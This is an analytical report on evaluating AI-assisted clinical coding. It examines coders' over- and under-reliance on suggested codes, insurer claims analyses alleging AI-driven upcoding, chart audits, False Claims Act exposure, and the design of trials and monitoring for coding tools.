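Employers also influence which codes coders choose. Black Book Research, a market-research company, surveyed more than 4,000 people who work in health information management. According to ACDIS's *Upcoding a key concern for coders in 2025, survey says*, 18% reported pressure from their employer to code fraudulently for financial gain. Norwood's *Upcoding, AI, audits, ICD-11 all keeping medical coders up at night*, a company blog post about what seems to be the same survey, adds that 94% had concerns about the accuracy and nuance of AI-generated codes. Despite the survey's size, its results could misrepresent the profession if worried people were more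 likely to reply.

If the 18% is roughly right, a log of accepted suggestions mixes over-trust with pressure from managers. One coder may accept an unsupported code because she believes the software, and another because her manager wants the revenue, but the log records both in the same way. Training the second coder to doubt the tool would achieve nothing, since she already doubts it. A confidential interview might reveal the difference, though a coder may hesitate to admit to something that could be illegal.

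Money also affects which suggestions people examine. Pine and Bossen's earlier study of documentation specialists, *Good organizational reasons for better medical records*, found that reimbursement was the main value guiding the specialists' attention. A specialist may therefore ignore a correct suggestion because the code doesn't affect payment, not because they distrust the tool. Anyone measuring under-reliance by counting rejected correct codes would still include this case, and the missing code would still distort the hospital's statistics.

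### Time to check

Productivity targets limit how much coders can check. The 2022 paper *Automated clinical coding* reports that a coder in NHS Scotland usually handles about 60 cases a day, or seven to eight minutes for each, and that departments usually have a backlog that can last for months.

Suppose a tool offers ten codes per case and a coder needs 20 seconds to check each one against the record. The checks take 3 minutes 20 seconds, or 44% of a seven-and-a-half-minute case. If the hospital then raises the target to 80 cases a day because coders have a tool, each case gets about 5 minutes 40 seconds and the same checks take 59% of it. The coder has less time to read for conditions that the tool missed, and an observer who sees her skipping pages might blame over-trust when the target is the cause.

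By contrast, professional advice such as RACmonitor's *Is Knowing Clinical Criteria Sufficient to be a CDIS?* urges documentation specialists to read the chart to understand the patient's story, and not to "just accept or reject computer-assisted codes". Hospitals buy the software to save time, but reading the chart this way uses up much of the time saved.

### Doctors who get suggestions while writing

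Some hospitals use software that prompts doctors to add a diagnosis, or make one more specific, while they write their notes. About a third of the leaders in the ACDIS survey had it. Of those, 46% said it had improved performance, compared with 71% of those who used computer-assisted coding. Both figures are leaders' impressions. The prompting software was also newer, so it may have had less time to improve performance.

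Little published evidence shows how often doctors accept, edit or ignore such suggestions. Hospitals count the queries that documentation specialists send to doctors, but these counts are easy to misread. A product manager at Solventum describes an organisation that switched on a prompt about the type of encephalopathy, a disorder of brain function. Queries about encephalopathy fell, but the total stayed the same because the specialists moved on to more complex cases. The fall could mean that doctors were choosing the right type, but queries would probably also fall if doctors were choosing a wrong type, because the note would look complete.

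A workshop scenario in the Journal of AHIMA, the magazine of the American Health Information Management Association, shows how such an error can spread. A doctor misuses the prompting software and records the wrong type of heart failure. A second AI tool then proposes wrong codes, which mislead both a novice documentation specialist and a fairly experienced coding manager. The case is a teaching exercise, not evidence of how often this happens. It illustrates over-reliance that checking codes against the record cannot catch, because the record itself is wrong.

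### Indirect evidence from AI-drafted notes

More is known about AI scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the note. Accepting a paragraph is a different decision from accepting a code, so this evidence is indirect. It is still relevant because coders work from these notes, and an error in an unchecked sentence can lead to a wrong code.

The most useful figures come from a 2024 pilot at the University of California, Davis, whose results appeared in *JMIR Medical Informatics* in 2026. *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?* (Bala, 2026), a commentary by an analyst who writes for a billing-services company, reports that doctors signed nearly 15% of the notes without edits and changed a median of 9% of the words. The evaluators found 94.7% of notes free of serious errors. One faulty note recorded diabetes in a patient who didn't have it, and another told a patient to start taking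 aspirin that no doctor had prescribed.

Bala treats the unedited notes as a sign of automation bias, but the two percentages cannot establish that. If 5.3% of drafts had a serious error and doctors edited good and bad drafts equally often, about eight notes in every 1,000 would have been both faulty and unedited. That number would be zero if doctors always corrected serious errors, and 53 if they left every faulty draft alone. To find out which case is closest, an analyst would have to compare edits with errors note by note. Even an edited note may contain an unchecked error, since a doctor can tidy the wording of one paragraph and miss an error about diabetes in the next.

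Bala more convincingly suggests that a practice should watch for a doctor who stops editing altogether. This requires only a log of each doctor's edits over months. If a doctor edited four notes in five in January and one in twenty by June, the doctor either has a much better tool or has stopped reading carefully. A colleague could review a few of the unedited notes to see which.

Clinicians' comments suggest other reasons for using or ignoring a draft. In the pilot described in *Write on Paper, Wrong in Practice* (2025), one clinician complained that the software presented the patient's account as the clinician's observations and left out recommendations. Several said they had no time to engage with the tool on top of their usual work. In a usage log, their low use would look like distrust. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, an analysis of clinicians' discussions,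 found that many valued scribes less for speed than for complete documentation, help with coding, and wording that satisfies payers. Doctors with those aims may have little reason to delete an extra diagnosis.

*Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 British general practitioners, of whom 29 added comments. One wrote that the notes "miss important bits", another that they make every consultation look the same, and a third that they don't capture the uncertainty of general practice. These are brief remarks from a small minority, but the last one directly affects coding. If the scribe drops "probable" from "probable pneumonia" in an American outpatient note and the doctor signs it, the coder will enter pneumonia instead of the symptoms, which is correct according to the record.

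## Insurance claims and audits of deployed tools

Codes that a coder approves usually end up on a bill to an insurer. Insurers hold millions of these bills, so they can detect changes in coding that a trial with ten coders could not. In September 2026, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), a federation of American health insurers, used such data to argue that hospitals' AI tools had helped add $942 million to its members' costs. This is the estimate mentioned in the first section.

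### What the $942 million measures

*AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026) covers hospital stays in 2024 and 2025, with 2023 as the baseline. It attributes $653 million of the extra costs to secondary diagnoses, which can move a stay into a higher-priced payment group. BCBSA's member companies insure over 100 million people, so the total is about $9 per person over two years.

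The $942 million is the estimated cost of the whole increase in recorded complexity, whatever caused it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026), BCBSA's head of data science, Luke Chalker, acknowledged that "multiple factors" contribute and said the findings suggest AI tools are playing a role.

BCBSA's evidence against AI is that coding became more complex as more than 60% of hospital systems began using AI coding tools, with no matching rise in care. Among people having major bowel surgery, hospitals recorded 55% more partial blockages of the intestine and 33% more cases of excess acid in the body at the end of 2025 than at the start of 2023. They also recorded more anaemia, but gave no more blood transfusions. The percentages are hard to interpret without the starting rates, since a rise from 2% to 3.1% of patients and a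 rise from 20% to 31% are both increases of 55%.

Neither Niasse nor Bot Mutiny explains how BCBSA identified the hospitals using AI, or which hospitals it compared them with. The September analysis builds on research BCBSA published in March, which is easier to examine.

### How the March analysis worked

Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, analysed commercial insurance claims for hospital stays from April 2022 to March 2025. They kept only the kinds of stay that have more than one price level, and called a stay complex if its codes put it in a higher level. They then estimated what the stays would have cost if the share of complex ones had not changed. For a single kind of stay, the calculation amounts to:

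> Extra spending = number of stays × (new complex share − old complex share) × (price of a complex stay − price of a simple one)

If the share of complex stays rises from 50% to 55% across 10,000 stays, and each complex stay costs $5,000 more than a simpler one, the extra spending is $2.5 million. The formula has no term for AI, and a real increase in illness would raise the result just as much as a change in coding. Wennberg and colleagues estimate that inpatient costs per member rose about 9% from 2023 to 2024, and attribute roughly a fifth of that rise to coding.

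Wennberg and colleagues also split the hospitals by how fast their coding had changed. In the 10% with the largest increase, the complex share rose from 46.8% to 59.8%. In the rest, it rose from 51.2% to 55.4%. They conclude that the fast-growing tenth drove much of the increase. But if all the hospitals were the same size, that tenth would account for only about a quarter of it. And because the group was chosen for its rapid growth, it would stand out from the rest with or without AI.

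The timing only loosely matches the adoption of AI. Wennberg and colleagues describe 2022–2023 as a baseline before significant AI adoption, yet the fast-growing hospitals had already reached 54.2% by the last quarter of 2023, when more than half of their total rise had occurred. Some may have adopted tools early. But Wennberg and colleagues also cite a federal inspector's finding that Medicare billing shifted towards more severe stays between 2014 and 2019, well before hospitals had today's tools.

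To link the pattern to AI, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA) looked at hospitals that had publicly announced they were using AI, or whose vendor had. In one example from its *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, a facility's complexity rating rose 6.7% after the announcement, compared with 0.9% at others in the same state. BCBSA then found other hospitals that "followed the same patterns" as the known AI users.

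Public announcements are a reasonable way to find some users, but they miss hospitals that adopted a tool quietly and don't show which departments used it. Looking for similar patterns is a much weaker method, because a rise in complexity used to identify likely AI users cannot also be evidence of what AI does. A better comparison would record when each hospital switched its tool on, match that hospital with a similar one that had not yet done so, and follow both. ACDIS's *AI scribes indicate a shift in coding intensity and reimbursement* describes a separate study that comes closer to this design. That study found that outpatient coding became more intense after hospitals adopted AI scribes.

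### Were the patients sicker?

The March report's main test concerned anaemia caused by blood loss after childbirth, code D62. Wennberg and colleagues compared hospitals where use of this code had grown by at least 30% with hospitals where it had grown less or not at all:

| Share of maternity stays | Early 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High-growth hospitals: anaemia code | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| High-growth hospitals: transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% |
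| Other hospitals: anaemia code | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Other hospitals: transfusion | 1.1% | 1.1% |

(The early 2022 figures are for the second quarter, because Wennberg and colleagues left out the first to limit distortion from COVID-19.)

At the high-growth hospitals, the code became three times as common while transfusions rose by only 0.4 percentage points, so a sudden increase in severe bleeding is unlikely. But transfusion is a poor test of whether a code is correct, because doctors often treat milder anaemia with iron, and under the CDC rules described in the first section, monitoring a condition can be enough to justify coding it. Even at the other hospitals, no more than about one in seven women with the code had a transfusion.

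The high-growth hospitals also started far below the rest. Nearly half of their increase only brought them up to the rate already normal elsewhere, which could mean they had been missing cases. The remaining rise, from 8% to 12%, is harder to explain that way.

The American Hospital Association (AHA) replies that hospital patients really are sicker. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) attributes 19% of the growth in hospital expenses from 2019 to 2024 to sicker, more complex patients, and cites an analysis of the case-mix index, a standard measure of severity. The index is weak evidence in this dispute because hospitals calculate it from patients' payment groups, which depend on the codes, so it also rises when a tool adds unsupported diagnoses.

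The AHA's point about outpatient care is stronger. Hospitals now treat many simpler cases without admitting the patient, so the patients they do admit are sicker on average. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 admissions, half of them complex, and 80 of the simple cases move to its outpatient clinic. The complex share rises from 50% to about 54%, even though patients' health and coders' habits haven't changed. Such a shift alone could produce a rise as large as the one at the slower-growing 90% of hospitals. It doesn't explain the anaemia figures well, because most births still take place in hospital.

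### Upcoding or recovered omissions

Insurers pay less when they can refuse or downgrade a code, and hospitals earn more when the code stands. Blue Health Intelligence, the company behind the March analysis, belongs to BCBSA and some of its members (BenefitsPRO, 2026). *Health plans say AI is pushing healthcare costs higher* (Olsen, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of the insurers in a PwC survey named hospitals' and doctors' AI documentation and coding tools among the top three causes of rising costs. The survey shows how widely insurers hold this view, but it is not independent evidence that these tools raise costs.

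Vendors agree with insurers that the tools raise revenue. Wennberg and colleagues list vendors' advertisements, including one that promises hospitals five dollars for every dollar spent and a case study of an Arkansas hospital that gained $5.3 million a year. The dispute is about whether the extra codes are right. LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* that vendors insist they are correcting years of under-documentation. An expert on the hospitals' side also attributed the increase to more accurate documentation, speaking to HFMA (2026), an association for healthcare finance staff.

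*Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026) reports that Razia Hashmi, BCBSA's vice president of clinical affairs, said there may be "an element of correct coding" but thought upcoding more likely. She argues that coding should not diverge between similar hospitals treating similar patients. It could still diverge for innocent reasons. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* notes that not all documentation departments review maternity cases, but those that do often record anaemia from blood loss. A hospital that began reviewing these cases in 2023 would show a sudden jump in anaemia codes even if every new code was correct.

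Bot Mutiny reports that Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University and a more independent source, told CNBC that many of the added diagnoses are legitimate and that hospitals had failed to capture them before, but that others make no difference to the patient's care. For example, the coder left out the invented pneumonia patient's low sodium because the doctor had not commented on it. A tool that scans laboratory results could flag it, and the doctor could then add a line about it to the notes. Coding it would then follow the rules and might raise the payment, although her treatment was the same. BCBSA would count this as added cost without added care, while the hospital could call it complete coding.

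### What a claim leaves out

A claim contains the final codes. It does not include the record, the tool's suggestions or what the coder did with them, so very different events at the hospital can produce the same claim:

| Cause of the extra code | What happened | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | The coder approved a suggestion that the record did not support | The record and a log of suggestions and responses |
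| Recovered omission | The tool found a condition that coders used to miss | Records from before and after the tool arrived |
| Tool settings | Managers switched on prompts for codes that raise payment | The settings and the dates they changed |
| Changed documentation | A scribe or prompt led the doctor to write more | Drafts and final versions of the notes |

Only the first row describes a coder who trusted the tool too much. With the settings in the third row, a coder might judge every suggestion correctly and the hospital's bills would still rise, because the tool never prompts her to look for codes that leave the payment unchanged or lower it. Claims could hint at such settings, since a tool that recovers missed conditions of every kind should also make codes with no effect on payment more common. If only the profitable codes increase, managers have probably set up the tool to raise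 revenue, although those codes could still be correct.

Claims are even less useful for detecting under-reliance. The bill doesn't show when a coder has rejected a correct suggestion. If she misses a condition because the tool missed it, the bill is lower, and insurers studying rising costs have little reason to investigate. A hospital could therefore have serious problems with both over-reliance and under-reliance but look normal in the claims data, because the extra codes and the missing ones could cancel out.

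### What a chart audit adds

A chart audit compares the codes with the patient's record. Suppose auditors examine 1,000 births from before a hospital installed a tool and 1,000 from after, and read the record of every woman, whether or not she has the anaemia code:

| | Before the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Coded, and the record supports it | 35 | 70 |
| Coded, but the record does not support it | 5 | 50 |
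| Not coded, but the record would support it | 45 | 10 |
| Anaemia codes on the claims | 40 | 120 |
| Women whose record supports the code | 80 | 80 |

An insurer with only the claims would see use of the code triple. The audit shows that the women were no sicker. Of the 80 added codes, 35 record conditions that had previously been left out and 45 are unsupported, so both sides in the dispute would be partly right.

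Most insurer audits cover only the records that carry the code. In this example, they would find that 50 of the 120 codes were wrong but miss the fall in omissions from 45 to 10. Looking for omissions takes a lot of reading because they are rare. If the auditors read only 100 of the 960 uncoded records from before the tool and found five omissions, the true number could be from about 16 to 108.

Even the full audit does not show that coders over-relied on the tool. To show that, the auditors would need to know which of the 50 unsupported codes the tool had suggested. Some could have come from coders' own mistakes, and others from a doctor who wrote "anaemia" in the notes without good reason. Under the CDC rulebook, coders rely on the provider's statement that the patient has a condition, not on clinical criteria, so a coder may follow the rules and still enter a code that a medical auditor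 rejects.

The March report includes one chart audit. A Blue Cross plan examined maternity cases at a hospital system where the share of maternity stays coded for anaemia had risen from 2.9% in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024. Fewer than 20% of the cases met established clinical criteria, according to the plan's senior clinical executive.

This is the strongest evidence of unsupported coding in the dispute. If the audited cases were typical of 2024, fewer than 4.7% of maternity stays that year had a justified anaemia code. More than three-quarters of the increase would then be unsupported, even if every code in 2022 was wrong, and adding codes that had previously been missed could explain less than a quarter of it.

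But the audit has important limits. The plan chose one of the most extreme hospital systems in the country, and its own obstetrician helped judge the cases. The March report omits the number of cases, the criteria and the name of the AI tool, if there was one. The criteria may have been strict, because 4.7% is well below the 8% that is normal at hospitals with little growth. Auditing some of those hospitals the same way would show whether they also overcode anaemia or whether the auditors were stricter than most doctors. Competent reviewers often disagree about a code, so the results of a single insurer's audit depend partly on who carries it out.

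Hospitals could respond with their own audits. The American Hospital Association says its members maintain robust auditing, and publishing the results would support their case far more than the case-mix index does. The Liège review is only a partial model for these audits, because its coders judged the AI's output rather than the decisions of coders who had used it.

### Who answers for an approved code

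In the United States, the hospital or doctor who submits a claim is responsible for it, whether a person or a program chose the codes. The most serious legal risk comes from the False Claims Act, which applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money or causes someone else to submit one. The Act makes no exception for codes that software suggested. "Knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. The government does not have to prove intent to defraud, but an honest mistake does not violate the Act. A defendant found liable can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim.

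The Act would not normally cover the March analysis because it concerns private insurance. Private insurers mainly use their contracts with hospitals to refuse or reclaim payment, though fraud laws can also apply.

Suppose Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, had paid for the births in the example. A coder who approves one unsupported anaemia code after reading the record has made a mistake. The hospital must repay the money, generally within 60 days of discovering the error, but it has not broken the False Claims Act. If a manager then learns from the audit that 50 of the 120 codes are unsupported and leaves the tool unchanged, the hospital will find it much harder to claim ignorance. In *SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the test is what the defendant actually believed at the time. Emails, audit results and usage logs could be evidence of that belief. A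 vendor that knowingly set up a tool to produce false codes could also be liable for causing the false claims.

The coder has less at stake financially than her employer, which received the money, but she could lose her job over a bad audit, and this may make her more cautious. Auditors who check only the codes on the bill will penalise her for accepting a wrong suggestion but won't notice when she rejects a correct one. Some extra caution is reasonable when wrong codes have serious consequences, as in the signal detection example, but a coder who is too cautious will reject many correct codes.

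Making a coder responsible for every code can also lead her to approve AI suggestions passively. A hospital may want her name on each code because it looks like proof of human review, but give her too many cases to review properly. She may assume that the compliance department has vetted the tool, while the department assumes that she is checking each code. Vanessa Moldovan, who works for a company that sells AI for healthcare administration, told CNBC that she opposes fully autonomous coding and fears that people are "in danger of trusting it too much".

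Insurers offer similar assurances about their own software. Chalker says a qualified clinician always reviews a clinical denial, while the AHA complains that insurers use automated systems to downgrade and deny claims. In either case, a reviewer's signature is weak evidence without a record of how often reviewers disagree with the software and how often they are right when they do.

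## How to design a full evaluation of an assisted coding system

Claims data, usage logs, interviews and trials each leave out part of what a hospital needs to know before it relies on a coding tool. A five-step evaluation can cover most of it.

| Step | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Test the tool on local records | Which mistakes does it make here, and how often? |
| Run it unseen beside normal coding | What do coders get right and wrong without it? |
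| Test coders with planted errors | Which mistakes do they let through, and which good suggestions do they reject? |
| Run a randomised trial in normal work | How does the tool change accuracy, time and payment? |
| Monitor after adoption | Do the results last? |

### Before coders see the tool

The hospital first runs the tool on a few hundred of its own past records and compares the output with codes assigned by people who have not seen that output. Accuracy figures from elsewhere are a poor substitute. Dai and colleagues' best model had an F1 score of 0.779 at the Kaohsiung hospital but only 0.636 at a second Taiwanese hospital, where doctors spread the relevant details across different parts of the record.

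The list of the model's errors is more useful than its overall score, because researchers can later plant errors of the same kinds and test coders on mistakes like those they will meet at work. The Kaohsiung model, for example, sometimes chose the wrong body site within the right family of codes, or added a symptom code when the record already named the disease behind the symptom.

Next, the tool runs on incoming records while coders work as usual, without seeing its output. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) calls this "shadow mode". It shows how well the tool handles live records, some of which are still incomplete. It also shows how often coders working alone enter the same wrong codes as the tool and miss the same conditions, which is the baseline for judging over-reliance. An expert should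 check the charts where coder and tool disagree, plus a random sample of those where they agree, because both can make the same mistake.

### How many wrong suggestions a test needs

Suppose the hospital wants to know whether a new screen design cuts the share of wrong codes that coders accept from 30% to 20%. Two groups of coders see the same wrong suggestions, each group with a different screen. By the usual standards, the test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (its power) and a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The corresponding *z* values are 0.84 and 1.96:

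> Wrong suggestions per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

This formula treats every decision as independent. The correction for repeated decisions by the same coder is called the design effect:

> Design effect = 1 + (wrong suggestions per coder − 1) × within-coder correlation

With 20 wrong suggestions per coder and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95. Each group then needs about 566 wrong suggestions, or 29 coders. The total of 58 is far more than the 15 people in the Easy-ICD trial or the ten in Kaohsiung.

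The correlation is hard to guess. A value of 0.05 means that about two-thirds of coders have a true acceptance rate within 10 percentage points of the 30% average. In the MIT experiment, one person accepted 8% of wrong labels and another 58%, so the real value could be higher:

| Wrong suggestions per coder | Coders per group if correlation is 0.05 | Coders per group if correlation is 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
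| 10 | 43 | 69 |
| 20 | 29 | 56 |
| 40 | 22 | 50 |

Recruiting more coders helps much more than showing each coder more errors. A small pilot would give a better estimate of the correlation. Chomutare and colleagues found few similar studies to base their sample size on, so they tried three guesses at the effect and wrote that a pilot was necessary.

A crossover design, in which each coder uses both screens in random order and on different charts, needs far fewer people. About 16 coders in total would be enough, with 20 wrong suggestions on each screen. This assumes that a coder's general readiness to accept suggestions is the same on both screens, but someone who notices several errors on the first may be more careful on the second.

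### Why plant errors

Natural errors from a good tool are too rare to study quickly. If 5% of suggestions are wrong and the tool makes five per chart, a coder sees one wrong suggestion every four charts and must code 80 charts to see 20. At the Taiwanese average of 22 minutes per record, that takes about 29 hours per coder, or about 1,700 hours for 58 coders.

If researchers plant one wrong code in every second chart, each coder sees 20 wrong codes in 40 charts, which take just under 15 hours to code. She also sees about 170 correct suggestions, so the same test measures under-reliance.

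However, the planted errors raise the share of wrong suggestions from 5% to about 15%, which may make coders more alert than usual. Planting one error in every chart would halve the time again but raise the share to about 24%. Each coder's 40 charts also contain about nine natural errors, which provide a partial check. If coders across the study accept natural errors much more often than planted ones, the planted ones are probably too obvious.

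Researchers also need to withhold some correct suggestions, because the MIT participants overlooked concepts the tool had missed more often than they accepted wrong labels. These omissions need their own sample size, because the number of wrong codes coders accept can't be used to estimate how many missing codes they would add.

### Planting errors in live work

Coders in a test session have no backlog and few interruptions, so researchers may want to plant errors in the ordinary queue instead. The hospital would then risk billing for a condition it knows the patient does not have. It would struggle to defend the code as an honest mistake under the False Claims Act, because its own researchers made it up. The code might also reach the patient's record and mislead a doctor.

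The software should hold every affected chart until someone has removed the planted codes and added any correct codes the coder missed because the researchers withheld them. If the tool learns from its users, the researchers must also keep coders' decisions on these charts out of its training data.

A safer method is to mix copies of already billed charts into the queue, so there is nothing to bill. Some coders may recognise a chart, but for most hospitals this is a small drawback compared with the benefit of removing the legal risk.

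Researchers should ask coders for consent. The experts who worked with Vasey and colleagues agreed that the users of a clinical AI system are study participants, so researchers might logically ask for their consent. Coders can agree to have some suggestions altered over the next three months without knowing which charts are affected. The consent page for the Easy-ICD trial is a useful model. It explained the study's purpose and participants' rights, recorded their agreement, and directed anyone who declined out of the study.

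That trial also collected no identifying information. A live study cannot be fully anonymous, because researchers have to link each coder's decisions, but they can replace names with numbers and keep the key from managers.

Managers should never use the results to appraise staff. Doing so would be unfair and would distort the measurement, because a coder who thinks her job depends on catching planted errors will reject more suggestions, including correct ones. Researchers can still show each coder her own results in private afterwards, which gives her feedback she rarely gets at work.

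### A trial with staggered starts

A test with planted errors measures how coders respond to the tool's mistakes. To find out whether the tool improves coding overall, the hospital has to randomise who gets it. In the simplest design, half the coding teams receive the tool and the other half wait until the trial ends.

Hospitals may prefer a stepped-wedge trial, in which every team starts without the tool and the teams switch to it one after another, in random order, until all of them have it. *The stepped wedge cluster randomised trial* recommends the design for changes to services, where political or practical limits often rule out other rigorous designs. With three teams, the schedule might be:

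| | Months 1–2 | Months 3–4 | Months 5–6 | Months 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First team drawn | No tool | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| Second team drawn | No tool | No tool | Tool | Tool |
| Third team drawn | No tool | No tool | No tool | Tool |

A stepped wedge trial lets the hospital train one team at a time, and every team eventually gets the tool. But as in Kaohsiung, most of the work with the tool happens late in the trial, so the analysis has to adjust correctly for other changes over time. *Reflection on modern methods* argues that this puts the stepped wedge at greater risk of bias than an ordinary trial that randomises whole groups. A hospital that can keep half its teams waiting for a few months should run the ordinary trial instead.

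Three teams are also too few, because one unusual team could decide the result. Randomising individual coders gives more units to compare, although colleagues may tell each other what the tool suggests. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations to Monitor and Evaluate* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at the University of Wisconsin that randomised individual clinicians. The 66 clinicians started using an AI scribe in three waves over 24 weeks.

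The Wisconsin trial's main outcome is clinicians' well-being, so it was not designed to measure reliance on suggested codes. Its preparatory phase is more relevant because it revealed a problem that a test of the AI alone would not have. The new note template that came with the scribe left out a list of the visit's diagnoses, which the old template had inserted automatically. The accuracy of diagnosis documentation fell from 79% to 35%, and returned to 80% after the team restored the list and retrained users.

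A trial of a coding tool should measure time per chart, the payment group, and accuracy against codes assigned by people who do not know which charts had AI help. Coders who refuse to use the tool should stay in the analysis.

The hospital should also keep the same version of the tool throughout and avoid changes to the code set, such as the one that cut the Kaohsiung trial short. An American hospital that starts in November has almost a year before the next October update.

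Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* that conventional randomised trials suit AI badly, because they often take years and the model may be out of date by the time they end. This objection is weaker for coding, where each chart yields a result within minutes and a trial can finish in months. The result still applies only to the version tested, so after a major update the hospital should at least repeat the test on local records and the planted errors.

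### Monitoring after adoption

Fosset and colleagues point out that a model's benefit can disappear while its accuracy stays the same, because its users have changed how they work. For example, a coding tool might keep the same F1 score for two years while coders gradually stop reading the record, and checking only the tool's output would not detect the change.

Usage figures can miss a failure too. The Wisconsin team tracked how often clinicians used the scribe, how long they spent on notes and how much they worked after hours. All three measures got worse in the four weeks when the template problem surfaced, but none of the changes was statistically significant. A manual review of 797 visits revealed the fall in accuracy.

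Monitoring should therefore rely mainly on a random sample of charts that someone recodes without seeing the tool's suggestions or the original codes. Recoding 50 charts a month would take about 18 hours. At the error rate assumed above, those charts would contain only 12 or 13 wrong suggestions, too few to estimate each month how often coders accept them. A year's sample would contain about 150, enough to estimate an acceptance rate of 30% to within about 7 percentage points at best.

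Software can take over only part of this work. Coders at Wisconsin spent 598 hours on manual review, so Afshar and colleagues built a checker from GPT-4o for the ten most common diagnoses. Its compliance scores had a correlation of 0.97 with those of professional coders, but it found only 66% of the codes that the professionals had assigned. Such a checker would therefore be a poor way to look for omissions, though it could help to choose records for a person to read. It may also overlook the same conditions as the coding tool if the two use similar models.

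Overall accuracy can hide trouble in small groups of codes, so the hospital should report three of them separately:

- **Rare codes.** A diagnosis that occurs in one chart in 500 would appear about once in a year's sample of 600. The hospital has to draw extra charts in which such diagnoses are likely.
- **New codes.** Coders may not yet know the codes from the latest update well enough to notice when the tool gets them wrong.
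- **Codes that raise payment.** A separate figure would show whether coders accept wrong suggestions more often when the code brings in money.

The hospital should also decide in advance what result would make it act. For example, if the share of missed codes rises by 10 percentage points, the hospital could switch from pre-filled codes to a list of suggestions until it finds the cause.

### Loss of skill

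Coders who always start from suggestions may become worse at working without them. The best recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, so it is indirect evidence about coding. *Augmentation or erosion?* found just one study that directly tested whether clinicians perform worse without AI after getting used to it. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

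Both tasks involve searching for things that are easy to overlook, so a similar decline among coders is plausible. But nobody randomised the Polish doctors, and a change in patients or season could explain some of their decline.

Less experienced staff are also at risk. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes losing a skill from "never-skilling", which is failing to develop it because the AI does the work, and "mis-skilling", which is learning the AI's mistakes. A trainee who has always had a list of suggestions may never learn to search a long record. A coder who has accepted the code for a current kidney stone in dozens of patients with only past stones may start entering it for such patients even when the AI doesn't suggest it.

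A hospital can check for all three by hiding the suggestions on a random 5% of charts, which is about one a day for a coder who takes 22 minutes per chart. It should compare the results on these charts with those from the shadow period and from current assisted work. Suppose coders find 80% of true codes alone before adoption and 85% with the tool. If they later find only 74% alone but still find 85% with the tool, the tool's apparent benefit grows from 5 points to 11, even though assisted coding has not improved.

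Trainees have no earlier coding record to compare against, so the hospital could randomly assign some of them to work without the tool for their first months, then test all the trainees without it.

### What reporting guidelines require

CONSORT-AI is the main guideline for reporting randomised trials of AI in health care. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) set it out in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*. It adds 14 items to the general checklist for trials. Researchers should state which version of the AI they used, what expertise and training its users needed, how its output contributed to decisions, and whether people used it differently from the plan. They should also report any analysis of the AI's errors, or explain why they did none.

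DECIDE-AI, the guideline by Vasey and colleagues, is for small, early studies in live care and covers human use in more detail. Researchers should report how much users agreed with the AI, why they didn't follow its advice when they disagreed, and how their performance changed with experience.

A coding study could follow both guidelines and still not measure reliance. Neither requires researchers to separate agreement with right suggestions from agreement with wrong ones, to count the codes that both tool and coder missed, or to say whether the reference codes came from staff who had used the tool. The DECIDE-AI experts left out trust because the field has no accepted way to measure it. They also dropped two items on health economics, which many of them considered a separate matter, but the effect on payment is central in coding.

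Many trials do not meet even the existing requirements. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, checked 74 reports against CONSORT-AI. Only 33.8% fully described how people interacted with the AI, 36.5% fully covered its errors, and 23.0% fully specified its version. The test was strict, since a report had to meet every part of an item to count. They add that CONSORT-AI does not cover the system prompt (the standing instructions to a language model) or the model's settings, either of which could change the codes that a tool suggests. A newer guideline, *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026), is specifically for studies of such models.

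### A smaller version

A hospital manager might object that all this is too expensive for an administrative tool that treats nobody. The objection is partly right. Few hospitals have 58 coders to spare, and a full randomised trial makes more sense for a vendor or a group of hospitals that can share the cost. But wrong codes still affect payments and patients' records, and a hospital with ten coders could learn a good deal from a much smaller evaluation:

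1. Two coders independently code each of 100 recent charts without the tool, and a third person settles their differences. The first two codings take about 73 hours in total. The hospital then runs the tool on the same charts and lists its errors.
2. Each coder works through 20 of these charts that she has not seen, using the tool. Each chart contains one planted wrong code and lacks one correct suggestion. This takes another 73 hours at most.
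3. Every month, someone recodes 20 random charts blind, including five that coders completed without the tool. This takes about 7 hours.

The second step would yield 200 decisions about planted wrong codes, equivalent to about 100 independent decisions after correcting for repeated decisions by the same coders. If coders accepted 30% of the wrong codes, the true acceptance rate would probably lie between 21% and 39%. That range is narrow enough to distinguish careful coders from a department that approves nearly everything, but too wide to compare two similar screens. The test could also understate the rate in daily work because it puts so many errors in so few charts.

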